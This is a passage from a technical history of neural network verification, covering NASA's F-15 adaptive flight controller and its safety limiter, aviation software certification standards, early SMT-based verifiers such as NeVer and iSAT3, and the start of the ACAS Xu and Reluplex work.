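Darrah and colleagues compared the rules with the network on a standard set of 150 iris flowers, and the two agreed on 82% of classifications. They had not yet found a good way to measure accuracy on flight data. An engineer could use such rules to help find a problem, but not to rule one out.

### A network that corrected the controls directly

The second generation, Gen 2, dropped the explicit estimates of derivatives. A reference model turned the pilot's stick movements into a desired motion, and an inverse of the aircraft model calculated the control surface positions that should produce it. Ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. An online-learning network added a further correction to the command, which made Gen 2 a neural network controller in the strict sense.

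Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give its equations. The correction is a weighted sum,

u = WᵀB,

where B contains products of sensor readings, commands and constants. For example, combining (1, q) with (1, α) gives the four terms 1, q, α and qα, where q is the pitch rate and α the angle of attack. The weights change according to

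dW/dt = −G(ZB + L|Z|W),

where Z measures the tracking error, G sets the speed of learning, and L controls how strongly the weights return towards zero. The last term does the same job as the κ term in the robot arm controller of Lewis and colleagues.

Bosworth's *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System* shows a simplified version for pitch with seven inputs, each multiplied by one weight. This version was close to a linear controller whose gains adjusted automatically.

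Larson and colleagues stated that a Lyapunov proof guaranteed bounds on the tracking error and the weights. However, Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, reported that the project's attempt to establish stability for verification and validation using Lyapunov methods "was not conclusive". This was probably because the proof applied to an idealised version of the algorithm. The flight software also ignored small errors, capped the weights and limited how fast commands could change, and a human pilot was part of the control loop.

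Jacklin (2006), in *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, made a similar point about such proofs in general. Lyapunov theory can show that learning errors stay bounded, but calculating the size of the bound requires knowing the real system's dynamics in detail. A proof that the error is finite is not enough to determine whether the aircraft will exceed 3 g.

### Making a faulty network survivable

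The team therefore cleared Gen 2 to fly without relying on the network to work correctly. The network ran on a single research computer, with no duplicate to check it, and its software met a lower assurance standard than the software on the four flight control computers. Burken and Larson assumed that any signal from the research computer could go "hard over", meaning that it might suddenly command an extreme control movement and hold it. The flight control computers had to limit the effects of such a failure and return the aircraft to its conventional controller.

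The requirements applied to the aircraft as a whole. A disengagement could change vertical acceleration by no more than 2 g and sideways acceleration by no more than 0.5 g, limits the pilots had insisted on. The loads on the structure had to stay below 80% of the design limit.

A simple monitor switched the network off when the aircraft left a permitted range of speeds, angles, rotation rates or accelerations. Simulation showed this was too late. In one test the monitor reacted to a pitch hardover at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll test the monitor never reacted, because the sideways acceleration stayed below its limit.

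Larson and colleagues solved this with a floating limiter, which placed a window around the network's command. Inside the window the command could change at any rate, and the window slowly followed it. If the command reached the edge, the limiter held it there, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command was still at the edge when the timer ran out, the limiter disconnected the network.

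Before any failure, the pitch window could move by up to 1 degree per second squared each second, and the time limit was 0.1 seconds. A command stuck at the edge of the window could therefore grow by only another 0.1 degrees per second squared before the network was switched off. After a simulated failure, the window moved faster because the network needed to make larger corrections. In the pitch test, the limiter reduced the peak from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

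To check structural loads, the team simulated rolls, steep turns and other manoeuvres, repeating each one with the hardover inserted half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one case with a canard failure and no limiter, the vertical acceleration peaked at 11 g and the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200% of the design limit. With the limiter, the peak was about 2.5 g and the load stayed below 80%. The team flew conditions that exceeded 80% in these simulations only if further runs with recorded pilot inputs gave acceptable loads.

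These runs tested the limiter against many hardovers but did not prove that it would contain every one. The limiter was still the right thing to test because its rules were fixed and much simpler than the learning network, and the safety argument did not depend on any assumption about the network's weights.

The team also tested the software in the usual way, with a scripted test for every requirement. Results from the desktop version of the network and the flight computer could never match exactly, because the aircraft's data bus converted 64-bit numbers to 16-bit ones. A proof about the desktop version would also have needed to account for that difference.

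### Failures in flight

In 2006 the team let the network learn and act during flight while software simulated two kinds of damage. One changed how the canards responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. The other froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected effect and also made the aircraft roll.

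Bosworth reported that the weights moved in the right direction and that turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. The canard failure was milder than planned because the real aircraft was more stable than its model. This error was safe for the test, but if the model had overestimated the aircraft's stability, the aircraft would have been harder to fly than the simulations had predicted.

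Before the frozen-stabilator tests, NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) had recorded difficulties with this type of controller and an adaptive network when a control surface failed. With the stabilator frozen in flight, the network reduced the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll, but it also made pilot-induced oscillation more likely, in which the pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the motion worse. Bosworth observed that the pilot was unconsciously compensating for the damage while the network was also adapting to it. A stability proof for the network and aircraft alone would not cover this interaction.

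Larson and colleagues took the pilot's inputs from one flight with a frozen stabilator and replayed them in the simulator. The aircraft's simulated angles and rotation rates matched the flight data closely. The network's yaw command did not match, but it was very small.

Burken and Larson reported that the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. Bosworth attributed the safety disengagements to very aggressive pilot inputs. Apparently, then, the limiter never had to stop a real hardover, and the only evidence that it could still came from the simulations.

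### Measuring confidence while the network learns

A limiter reacts to extreme commands, but a learning network can also make less obvious errors. *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, by Gupta and Schumann, presents a program that estimates how reliable the network's output is at each moment. The program treats the network's weights as uncertain, with probable values that depend on the data received so far, and calculates a range that should contain the correct output with 95% probability.

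The variance of a weighted sum u = WᵀB is BᵀΣB, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. For a single weight with a standard deviation of 0.1, that range is about ±0.2 when the input is 1 and ±0.6 when the input is 3.

In simulations of the F-15, the range was narrow in normal flight and widened after a control surface jammed. In the worst case, close to the limit of stability, the output oscillated widely and the range became very wide. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure and found that the range narrowed again as the network adapted. They also found that the network reduced the initial disturbance from some canard failures but made no difference to others.

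The measure can warn a pilot or an automatic system that the network has not yet adapted, but it does not guarantee that the network will adapt or that the aircraft can recover in the meantime. Even if every statistical assumption holds, the correct value lies outside the range 5% of the time, far more often than a critical aircraft system is allowed to fail.

### Why the software standards did not fit

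The F-15 was a research aircraft, so NASA could approve the flights under its own rules. A manufacturer of civil aircraft would have had to satisfy the FAA, which used the DO-178B standard. Under this standard, engineers trace every requirement through the design to the code that implements it and show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly.

Engineers can trace a requirement to a piece of code when that code has a specific job. Whether a neural network meets a requirement such as "the error must stay below 15%" depends on all of its weights, so engineers can trace the requirement to the network as a whole but not to any single weight. Mackall and colleagues noted that changing one weight can alter the network's response across the whole range of inputs.

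Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is even less informative. For the most critical software, DO-178B requires tests in which every condition in the code affects the outcome of a decision. A tanh network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every input, so it has hardly any decisions and a single test can run all of its code.

ReLU nodes do involve a decision, on or off, but testing both outcomes still proves little. The three ReLU nodes that produce the spike in the cart's controller are all off at 0.3 and all on at 0.4, so the 21 tests in the first section covered both outcomes of every decision. They missed the spike because they did not cover the combinations of outcomes that produce it.

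Learning during operation creates a different problem. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, explained that certified software must behave in service as it did in testing, and that DO-178B had no explicit guidance for adaptive systems. A learning program is still deterministic, since the same starting point and inputs always give the same result. But it may have to restart in flight from a different starting point, and no one can list in advance all the damage it might encounter. Jacklin and colleagues thought the real problems were whether learning converges, how quickly, and whether it remains stable.

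When a controller works well, its commands may change so little that sensor error disrupts its learning. For example, a program might estimate the effect of a control surface by dividing the change in the aircraft's motion by the change in the command. If the true ratio is 2 and the sensor error is 0.1, a command change of 1 gives an estimate of 2.1, but a change of 0.01 gives an estimate of 12. Engineers can switch learning off when the changes are this small, or add small deliberate movements to the controls, but Jacklin and colleagues warned that these fixes are very difficult to verify.

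In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, approached the problem through the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. They observed that networks in safety-critical systems were typically confined to advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Good test results were not enough, since British defence standards also called for analysis. They proposed four criteria:

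- The network computes the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

The criterion on hazardous outputs is an input-output property, and Kurd and Kelly suggested enforcing it with output monitors or bounds. The F-15's floating limiter did something similar from outside the network. The project was much further from meeting the criterion on learning, which requires that whatever the network has learned correctly stays correct. Kurd and Kelly noted that allowing a network to learn only during development would make the safety argument easier but reduce performance.

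They also wrote that analytical methods for certifying networks were completely absent. This was an overstatement, since Thrun and Zakrzewski had each shown how to prove bounds on the outputs of fixed networks. But it was a fair description of practice, and neither method handled networks that kept learning in flight.

### Aviation rules in December 2026

DO-178C replaced DO-178B in 2011 and came with a supplement on formal methods, which lets developers replace some tests with mathematical proofs. The supplement covers checking software against its stated requirements, but not how to state the requirements for a network trained on data.

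SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, have worked on that gap through a joint committee since 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need in order to accommodate machine learning in safety-critical systems. The committee's standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft.

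EUROCAE once planned to publish ED-324 by the end of 2025, and EUROCAE (2025) invited public comments on the draft that August. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026. The group's secretary, Radoslaw Zakrzewski of Simmonds Precision Products, is apparently the same engineer who patented the grid method for fuel gauges.

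The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued a 283-page concept paper with guidance for applications at Levels 1 and 2, where the system assists a person or works alongside one. These uses resemble the advisory roles that Kurd and Kelly described. EASA and Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a 2023 report, ForMuLA. EASA's announcement *Artificial Intelligence* describes a two-year project to identify concrete ways for developers to show that they have trained a system properly. In November 2025, EASA opened its first proposed regulatory material on trustworthy AI for comment.

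Learning in flight remains a separate problem. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes systems that finish learning before use from those that continue to learn in operation. A frozen network can be approved again after each change by its developer, like other software, but a controller like Gen 2 changes from second to second. ED-324 also does not fully cover systems trained by reinforcement learning, and EUROCAE plans a report on the gaps for June 2027.

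## The first automated solvers, 2005 to 2015

While aviation engineers argued over standards, a few researchers in formal methods tried their tools on neural networks. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does it. The first of these tried on neural networks was model checking, in which a computer explores every state that a model of a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a requirement.

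### A deadline for learning XOR

In 2005 Li Su, Howard Bowman and Brad Wyble of the University of Kent applied Uppaal, a model checker for systems with timing constraints, to a neural network. The title of their paper refers to applications in the verification of neural controllers, by which they meant controllers that learn during operation, like the one NASA was preparing to fly in its F-15. Such a controller has little time to adapt after sudden damage, so its learning has to converge before a deadline. Existing tools could monitor the learning in flight but could not guarantee at the design stage that it would succeed.

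Their example contained no plant and no controller. A network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output had to learn XOR, the function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR was a standard test because a single threshold element, such as Widrow's Adaline, cannot compute it. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a bias b, the element would need

b ≤ 0, w₁ + b > 0, w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

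Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is not positive, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, which contradicts the last condition.

Su, Bowman and Wyble modeled each neuron as a small machine that waits for its inputs, computes for 5 units of time, then sends its result and updates its weights by back-propagation. The network counts as successful when its output is on the correct side of 0.5. They required it to be successful within 5,000 units of time and to stay successful during all further training. Uppaal could not express this requirement directly, so they added a tester to the model that enters a state called Fail if the network is unsuccessful at the deadline or at any later time. This reduced the requirement to showing that Fail was unreachable, which Uppaal did.

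They argued that simulation could not have established this. But the result covers one task, with starting weights near 0.2 and time limits that they called arbitrary. XOR also has only four possible inputs, while a controller reads continuous measurements, so the work did not address the hard question of what a controller does between the tested inputs. They presented the work as a preliminary assessment and left realistic controllers for later.

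### Replacing each sigmoid with boxes

The 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, which the usual account takes as a starting point, did deal with continuous inputs. Their networks had fixed weights and a single hidden layer of m logistic nodes:

ν(x) = c₁σ(y₁) + … + c_mσ(y_m) + d,

where yⱼ is the weighted sum that enters hidden node j. They called a network safe if

for all x in I: l ≤ ν(x) ≤ h,

where I is a box of permitted inputs and l and h are limits on the output. The limits might stand for the reach of a robot arm or the smallest and largest dose of a drug. Zakrzewski had bounded the outputs of trained networks in the same sense, but with a procedure written for the purpose. Pulina and Tacchella wanted to give the question to a general-purpose solver.

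The logistic function stood in the way because it contains an exponential, and no algorithm can decide every formula that combines arithmetic with such functions. They therefore replaced the curve with a row of boxes. The logistic function is never steeper than ¼, so over any distance p it rises by at most p/4. If one divides the horizontal axis into cells of width p, then in the cell that starts at kp

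σ(kp) ≤ σ(x) ≤ σ(kp) + p/4.

A single box from 0 to p/4 is enough on the far left, where the curve is within p/4 of zero, and a similar box covers the far right. The solver now needs only linear arithmetic and a choice of box for each hidden node.

Each box contains the piece of curve it replaces, and adding intervals or multiplying them by weights never loses a possible value. The output interval computed from the boxes must therefore contain the real network's output. If all these intervals lie between l and h, so do all the real outputs, and the network is safe. A safe network can still fail this check, because the boxes also contain values that the curve never takes.

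A network with one logistic node, ν(x) = σ(x), shows what happens then. Suppose x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, and the claim is that the output never exceeds 0.8. The claim is true because the largest possible output is σ(1.2), or about 0.769.

1. With p = 0.5, the last cell starts at 1. Its box goes from σ(1) = 0.731 up to 0.731 + 0.125 = 0.856, which is above 0.8. The solver reports a possible violation between 1 and 1.2.
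2. The program tries the midpoint, 1.1, on the real network. The output is 0.750, so the counterexample is spurious, an artefact of the boxes.
3. The program reduces p, here to 0.25. The last cell still starts at 1, but its box now ends at 0.731 + 0.0625 = 0.794. All the other boxes are lower, and the claim is proved.

Pulina and Tacchella built this loop into a tool called NeVer. In each round, NeVer uses the solver HySAT to search for an interval of inputs that can push the output of the boxed network outside the limits. If HySAT finds none, the network is safe. If it finds one, NeVer runs the real network on the midpoint of that interval. If the real output is also outside the limits, the network is unsafe. Otherwise, NeVer divides p by a fixed rate and starts again. Counterexample-guided refinement, the established technique, uses a false alarm to decide which part of the model to improve.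 NeVer shrinks all the boxes equally wherever the alarm occurred, so Pulina and Tacchella called their version "counterexample-triggered".

They also stated that a smaller p always gives boxes that fit inside the old ones, which is not quite right because the edges of the cells move. When p falls from 0.5 to 0.455, the bottom of the box at x = 1.2 drops from 0.731 to 0.713. The boxes still contain the curve, so the proofs remain sound, but a smaller p can occasionally loosen a bound.

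For a single input point, each hidden node adds an uncertainty of p/4 times the size of its output weight to the network's output. With p = 0.5, three nodes with output weights of 2 give an output interval 0.75 wide, so p often has to be much smaller before the solver can prove anything useful.

### The arm that the network did not control

The case study was a PUMA 500, an industrial robot arm with six joints. The network took the six joint angles and predicted the position of the arm's tip along one axis. It had three hidden nodes, and Pulina and Tacchella trained it in 0.64 seconds on 141 examples from a simulator. They considered the region within 0.35 metres of the centre of the workspace safe. The tip was inside this region in every example, and they expected the network never to predict a position outside it.

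By ordinary standards the network was good. They estimated its error by leaving out one example at a time, retraining and predicting the missing one. The root-mean-square error was 2.4 centimetres and the largest error 12.3 centimetres. NeVer nevertheless found inputs that drove the prediction well outside the safe region. Starting from p = 0.5 and dividing by 1.1 at each refinement, it gave these results:

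| Limits on the output (metres) | Result | Rounds | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 1.95 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 3.15 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 6.87 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 6.16 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.79 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.80 |

The largest output therefore lies between 0.55 and 0.575 metres from the centre, and the guaranteed range is 64% wider than the intended one. The work was hardest near the true maximum, where only narrow boxes can separate safe from unsafe. By the eleventh round, p had fallen to about 0.19.

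Starting with narrow boxes would have been far slower. For the limits of ±0.65, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, about 30 seconds with p = 0.05 and almost 27 hours with p = 0.005. With p = 0.5, each hidden node has ten boxes, so three nodes give 1,000 combinations and twenty would give 10²⁰. A solver can discard most of these without trying each one, but the number grows so quickly that the method suits only small networks. The computation needed for Zakrzewski's grid, by contrast, depended mainly on the number of inputs.

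Pulina and Tacchella introduced the case study as one about "the control of" the arm, and later mentioned the limits "for which the controller was trained". But the network only converted joint angles into a position, so it was a model of the plant, and no motor command depended on it. Thrun's arm network of 1995 had the same role. Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had investigated the formal verification of such a learning method before, and they cited neither Thrun nor Zakrzewski. Their use of "control" and "controller" may explain part of the usual account, since a reader who skims the paper could easily take the network for a controller.

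A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, raised several objections to the case study. Adding vectors gives the tip's exact position without any learning. If an output must stay within limits, a line of code can clamp it there. It was also unclear what safety would mean for a network that classifies pictures instead of predicting a number.

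The point about vectors is fair, but it concerns the example, not the method. Clamping brings an absurd output into range but does not make it correct. For one set of joint angles, the network predicted 0.484 metres when the true position was 0.17. A clamp would have reduced the prediction to 0.35, which is still wrong by 18 centimetres but no longer looks suspicious. NeVer at least helps an engineer find such inputs.

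### Retraining on false alarms

Pulina and Tacchella also used the spurious counterexamples to improve the network. They reasoned that an input that takes the boxed network's output outside the limits is probably a weak spot of the real network too, even if the real output stays within them.

To test this, they took the first false alarm from the check of ±0.575, computed the true position with the simulator, added the pair to the training set and trained a new network. NeVer could guarantee ±0.4 for this network. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one randomly chosen extra example each, and the best guarantees ranged from ±0.47 to ±0.6. After a second round the guarantee was ±0.355, almost the intended range, while those for ten new comparison networks ranged from ±0.4 to ±0.56.

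The comparison with random examples makes this fairly convincing for one small network. One extra example among more than 140 would hardly matter if its position were unimportant, yet both times adding the false alarm worked better than adding any of the ten random examples. But Pulina and Tacchella had no theory to explain the effect, and they warned that retraining could also destroy a bound they had already proved.

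The method needs the true answer for each false alarm, but engineers mostly use neural networks where the true function is unknown. The automatic version of the repair therefore labels each false alarm with the network's own output. This worked less well but still tightened the guaranteed bound from ±0.575 to ±0.45. Checking the ±0.45 bound took three rounds and 3.11 seconds, most of it spent on training. With p kept at 0.5 and retraining alone, the same check took 36 rounds and 59 seconds, and the added examples equaled a quarter of the original data.

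Training a network on its own output probably helps, even though its error on that example is zero, because the network's actual output for a spurious counterexample is by definition within the limits, and the new example keeps it there during retraining. It can also reinforce a mistake. In the case above, the automatic version would have added 0.484 metres as the correct answer when the arm was really at 0.17. Tighter limits don't imply better predictions either, since a network that always outputs 0 satisfies every limit in the table.

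### Harder encodings and "local safety"

*Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2011), presented at a conference in Palermo in September 2011, compared the best SMT solvers on neural network safety problems. The paper cites HySAT, MathSAT 4 and CVC3, among other solvers. The problems proved hard for the solvers of the time, which limited the networks that could be verified in practice. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) followed with a more extensive evaluation in a journal and recommended network verification to solver developers as an outstanding challenge.

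The follow-up work used a harder robot task. The network received the positions and velocities of the joints and predicted the arm's internal forces and torques caused by gravity, inertia and the Coriolis forces that arise when several joints turn at once. Subtracting this prediction from a force sensor's reading gives the force exerted by whatever the arm is touching. The function is much harder to derive by hand than the position of the arm's tip, which answers one of the blog's objections. But the network again modeled the arm rather than controlling it.

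The solvers could not handle more than about 20 hidden nodes when given a whole network as one set of constraints. In a survey, Leofante and colleagues, including Pulina and Tacchella, put the limit of these early attempts in the tens of hidden nodes and concluded that the encoding would hardly scale to the deep networks of 2018.

The boxes themselves caused some of the difficulty. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) used a successor of HySAT to compare three ways of handling the logistic function: approximating it, building it from the solver's basic arithmetic, and adding a routine to the solver that narrows intervals through the curve directly. The last two clearly outperformed the approximation. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella drew on techniques from two newer verifiers, NNV and ERAN, for their later tool, *pyNeVer*.

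The 2012 work also went beyond limits on the output. Leofante and colleagues list two additions: global sensitivity, which concerns how strongly the output responds to changes in the input, and a local form of the safety condition. The 2016 blog post calls the second "local safety" and explains it roughly as follows: if an input is close to a training example, the output must be close to that example's output. Its author had only glanced at the article and did not claim to understand the property fully, but the description agrees with the survey's. For a training example with input x̂ and recorded output y, the condition becomes

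for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε ⇒ |f(x) − y| ≤ δ.

Local robustness, as defined in the first section, has the same form but compares f(x) with f(x̂), the network's output at the example, instead of with the recorded output y. Unlike local robustness, local safety requires the network to be accurate at the example. For instance, a network that always outputs 0 is robust, but if the recorded output is 0.3, it fails local safety for any δ below 0.3.

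If the network fits its examples well, the two properties are nearly interchangeable. If its error at the example is e, robustness with tolerance δ implies local safety with tolerance δ + e. Conversely, local safety with tolerance δ implies robustness with tolerance 2δ, because f(x) and f(x̂) are both within δ of y.

Local safety is also a data-dependent property. It was in print by 2012, before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples (small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it) in December 2013. The usual account is that data-dependent properties grew out of work on controllers. The same two researchers defined both an output bound and a data-dependent property within about two years, working on networks that modelled a robot arm and without any prompting from image classifiers.

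### A controller and its plant in one formula

The first of these solver studies to verify a neural controller in the strict sense, together with its plant, came from the University of Freiburg. In *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2015), Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues were concerned about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which come without a safety guarantee. They mentioned uses in autonomous driving, robots and brain stimulation against epileptic seizures. They knew of few earlier works on the problem and did not cite Pulina and Tacchella, although their own solver, iSAT3, was a successor of HySAT.

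They modeled a cart and pole with the equations that Barto and colleagues had used in 1983. A trained network took as input the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole, and returned the force to apply to the cart. It had to move the cart to a certain part of the track without letting the pole fall.

Scheibler and colleagues used bounded model checking, which writes out a fixed number of steps k as one long formula:

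x₀ ∈ I, x₁ = h(x₀, f(x₀)), …, x_k = h(x_{k−1}, f(x_{k−1})), x_k ∈ A,

where I is the set of starting states, A the set of unsafe ones, h the plant and f the controller. A solution is a run that ends in an unsafe state. If there is no solution, no run from I is in A at step k. Take the cart from the first section, which halves its distance to the mark at each step, and call every position beyond 0.3 metres unsafe. For k = 2 the formula requires x₂ = x₀/4 and x₂ > 0.3, which is impossible when x₀ is at most 1. The formula keeps the link between each state and the command that it produces, which the simple interval calculation for the same cart had lost.

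iSAT3 cannot handle differential equations, so the researchers copied the numerical approximation from the program that had trained the network. It divides each control step of 20 milliseconds into ten smaller ones, and writing them all out produced more than 400 constraints. A proof about this formula concerns the approximation. To carry it over to the differential equations one would also need a bound on the approximation error.

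iSAT3 solves such formulas by narrowing intervals, much as Thrun's analysis did. When no interval shrinks any further, the solver splits one and continues with the halves, and it records the reason for each contradiction so as not to run into it again. It may still end without an answer, holding a small box that might or might not contain a solution.

The direct translation performed badly. The solver spent most of its effort on intermediate results, often recalculating the same one many times because it processed the constraints in an unfavourable order. It also ignored very small improvements to an interval, to avoid endless sequences of them, and this left the intervals wider than necessary. Scheibler and colleagues therefore extended iSAT3 with five functions, one for the network's command and four for the next state of the cart and pole, so the solver had to handle only five quantities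 per step. They tried both versions on a simple problem, finding the states the system can reach from a given range, and on a harder one, determining whether it can reach a particular set of states.

| Property | Steps | Time with direct translation | Time with special functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 660 s | 0.40 s |
| Simple | 10 | out of memory | 0.70 s |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75 s |
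| Harder | 2 | 78 s | 0.48 s |
| Harder | 10 | over 900 s | 1.74 s |

Even with the new functions, rounding was a problem in long runs. iSAT3 rounds the ends of every interval outwards so that no solution is missed, and the extra width grows with each step. For 500 steps, the researchers had to replace the usual double-precision numbers with 1,024-bit numbers.

Five hundred steps cover ten seconds of motion, long enough for a badly controlled pole to fall. The runs for the harder property stop at ten steps, or 0.2 seconds. In that time, a one-metre pole that starts from rest at 1 degree on a stationary cart reaches a lean of only about 1.3 degrees. A proof over such a short period would provide little evidence about the controller, because the pole would hardly move even without control.

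The harder property requires the solver to work backwards from a state to the commands and earlier states that could have led to it. This is difficult with a logistic network because its exponentials are nested. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the problem was already challenging with 26 nodes. The plant accounted for much of the formula and of the difficulty, which Leofante and colleagues overlook when they group the study with the 2010 output bounds.

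Scheibler and colleagues concluded that their method could handle only short runs and very basic safety properties. They planned to investigate alternatives, including Lyapunov's stability theory.

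## Aircraft collision avoidance and the Reluplex solver, 2016 to 2017

The solvers of 2010 to 2015 could handle a few dozen hidden nodes at most, and most of the networks they checked did not control anything. In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of networks with 300 hidden nodes each, which are used to choose which way an aircraft should turn. These networks fit the usual account of the field's origin much better than Pulina and Tacchella's model of a robot arm does. But they also have a lot in common with Zakrzewski's fuel gauges, because engineers had trained the networks to replace a look-up table that needed too much memory.

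### A table of 600 million scores

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modeled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision problem in which the sensors do not reveal the exact state. They used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes to calculate how good each action is in each state.

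The result is a table of scores. In 2016 Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, listed its seven inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft
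- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- a_prev, the previous advisory

For each state, the table gives a score to each of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" lets the aircraft hold its course. Weak left and weak right are turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right are turns at 3. Julian and colleagues' formula picks the advisory with the highest score, but in the networks that Katz and colleagues verified, the lowest score is best.

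The system needs the score of each advisory, not just the best advisory, because its sensors are imperfect. To account for this uncertainty, it assigns weights to several possible states and chooses the advisory with the best weighted total score. It can also combine the scores for several intruders into one decision.

Dynamic programming produced a table of scores that took up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers thinned it by a factor of 180, removing states where the scores changed little. This left 120 million states with five scores each. These 600 million numbers still took up more than 2 gigabytes. Modern computers can easily store that much, but certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive. According to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), a version below 120 megabytes would fit on existing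 hardware.

### From one network to 45

Julian, Lopez and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the table. The first was to store parts of the table that were similar or mirror images of each other only once. The smallest table this produced still took up 173 megabytes, gave more alerts than the full table and reversed its advice more often. The second was a single neural network with seven inputs, six hidden layers and five outputs. It had about 600,000 weights and biases, which fit in 2.4 megabytes.

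Training this network on the ordinary squared error gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. In many states the two best scores are nearly equal, so a small error can swap them. The researchers put a heavier penalty on errors that made the best advisory look worse or another advisory look better. Where the table advised a turn, the network then chose the same turn 90 to 94% of the time, up from 72 to 74%. Across all the states in the table, the network's choice differed from the table's in about 2%, or some 2.4 million states.

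In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network led to 18% fewer near mid-air collisions than the table it had learned from. The table uses the scores of the nearest stored state, so its advice changes in jumps. The network's scores vary smoothly between states, which sometimes makes the aircraft turn earlier.

The network's weakness was that it took about 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. The system must handle up to 30 intruders, which can require hundreds of evaluations in the one second between advisories, and it runs on old, slow processors. Removing connections from the network did not help enough, because the errors had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone.

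The engineers solved the problem by splitting the network into 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of the table's nine values of τ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds) and five previous advisories. The system has to run only one of them for any given state. This step came after the 2016 paper, although accounts of the benchmark often conflate the two. Each of the networks that Katz and colleagues verified has the five remaining inputs, six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes and five outputs. Each has 13,305 weights and biases, and all 45 together have about 600,000, as many as the single large network. The 2018 paper describes a slightly smaller version with 45 nodes per layer, which ran 3% faster than the table.

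The first set of small networks was less safe than the large one. In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks led to 25% more near mid-air collisions than an updated version of the table. One cause was a penalty in the table for ending an alert while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty stopped abruptly at that distance, and a continuous network cannot reproduce a sudden jump well. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the network's output afterwards. With this and one other change, the networks led to slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, although they reversed their advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

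There is no sign that anyone fielded these networks. NASA's Ikhana aircraft flew with ACAS Xu in 2014, before the compression work appeared. Katz and colleagues called the networks an early prototype, and the 2018 paper called the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics "unprecedented". Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, still described them as a proposed way to save storage.

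### Simplex with broken ReLUs

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with Simplex", extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for deciding whether a set of linear equations and inequalities has a solution. Simplex keeps a list of equations called a tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of variables that are not basic. Every variable also has a lower bound, an upper bound and a current value. The current values always satisfy the equations but may break the bounds, and the algorithm repairs them one at a time:

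- **Update.** If a non-basic variable is out of bounds, simplex changes its value and recalculates the basic variables that depend on it.
- **Pivot.** If a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex first rearranges its equation so that it trades places with a non-basic one. The non-basic variable must still have room to move in the direction that helps.
- **Failure.** If a basic variable is out of bounds and no variable in its equation has room to move, there is no solution.

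Reluplex gives each ReLU node two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters it and f for the value that leaves it. The tableau contains the linear equations between one layer's f and the next layer's b. The rule f = max(0, b) is not linear, so it stays outside the tableau, and the current values may temporarily violate it, just as they may violate a bound. Reluplex thus avoids splitting every ReLU into "on" and "off" cases from the start, which would produce far too many linear problems.

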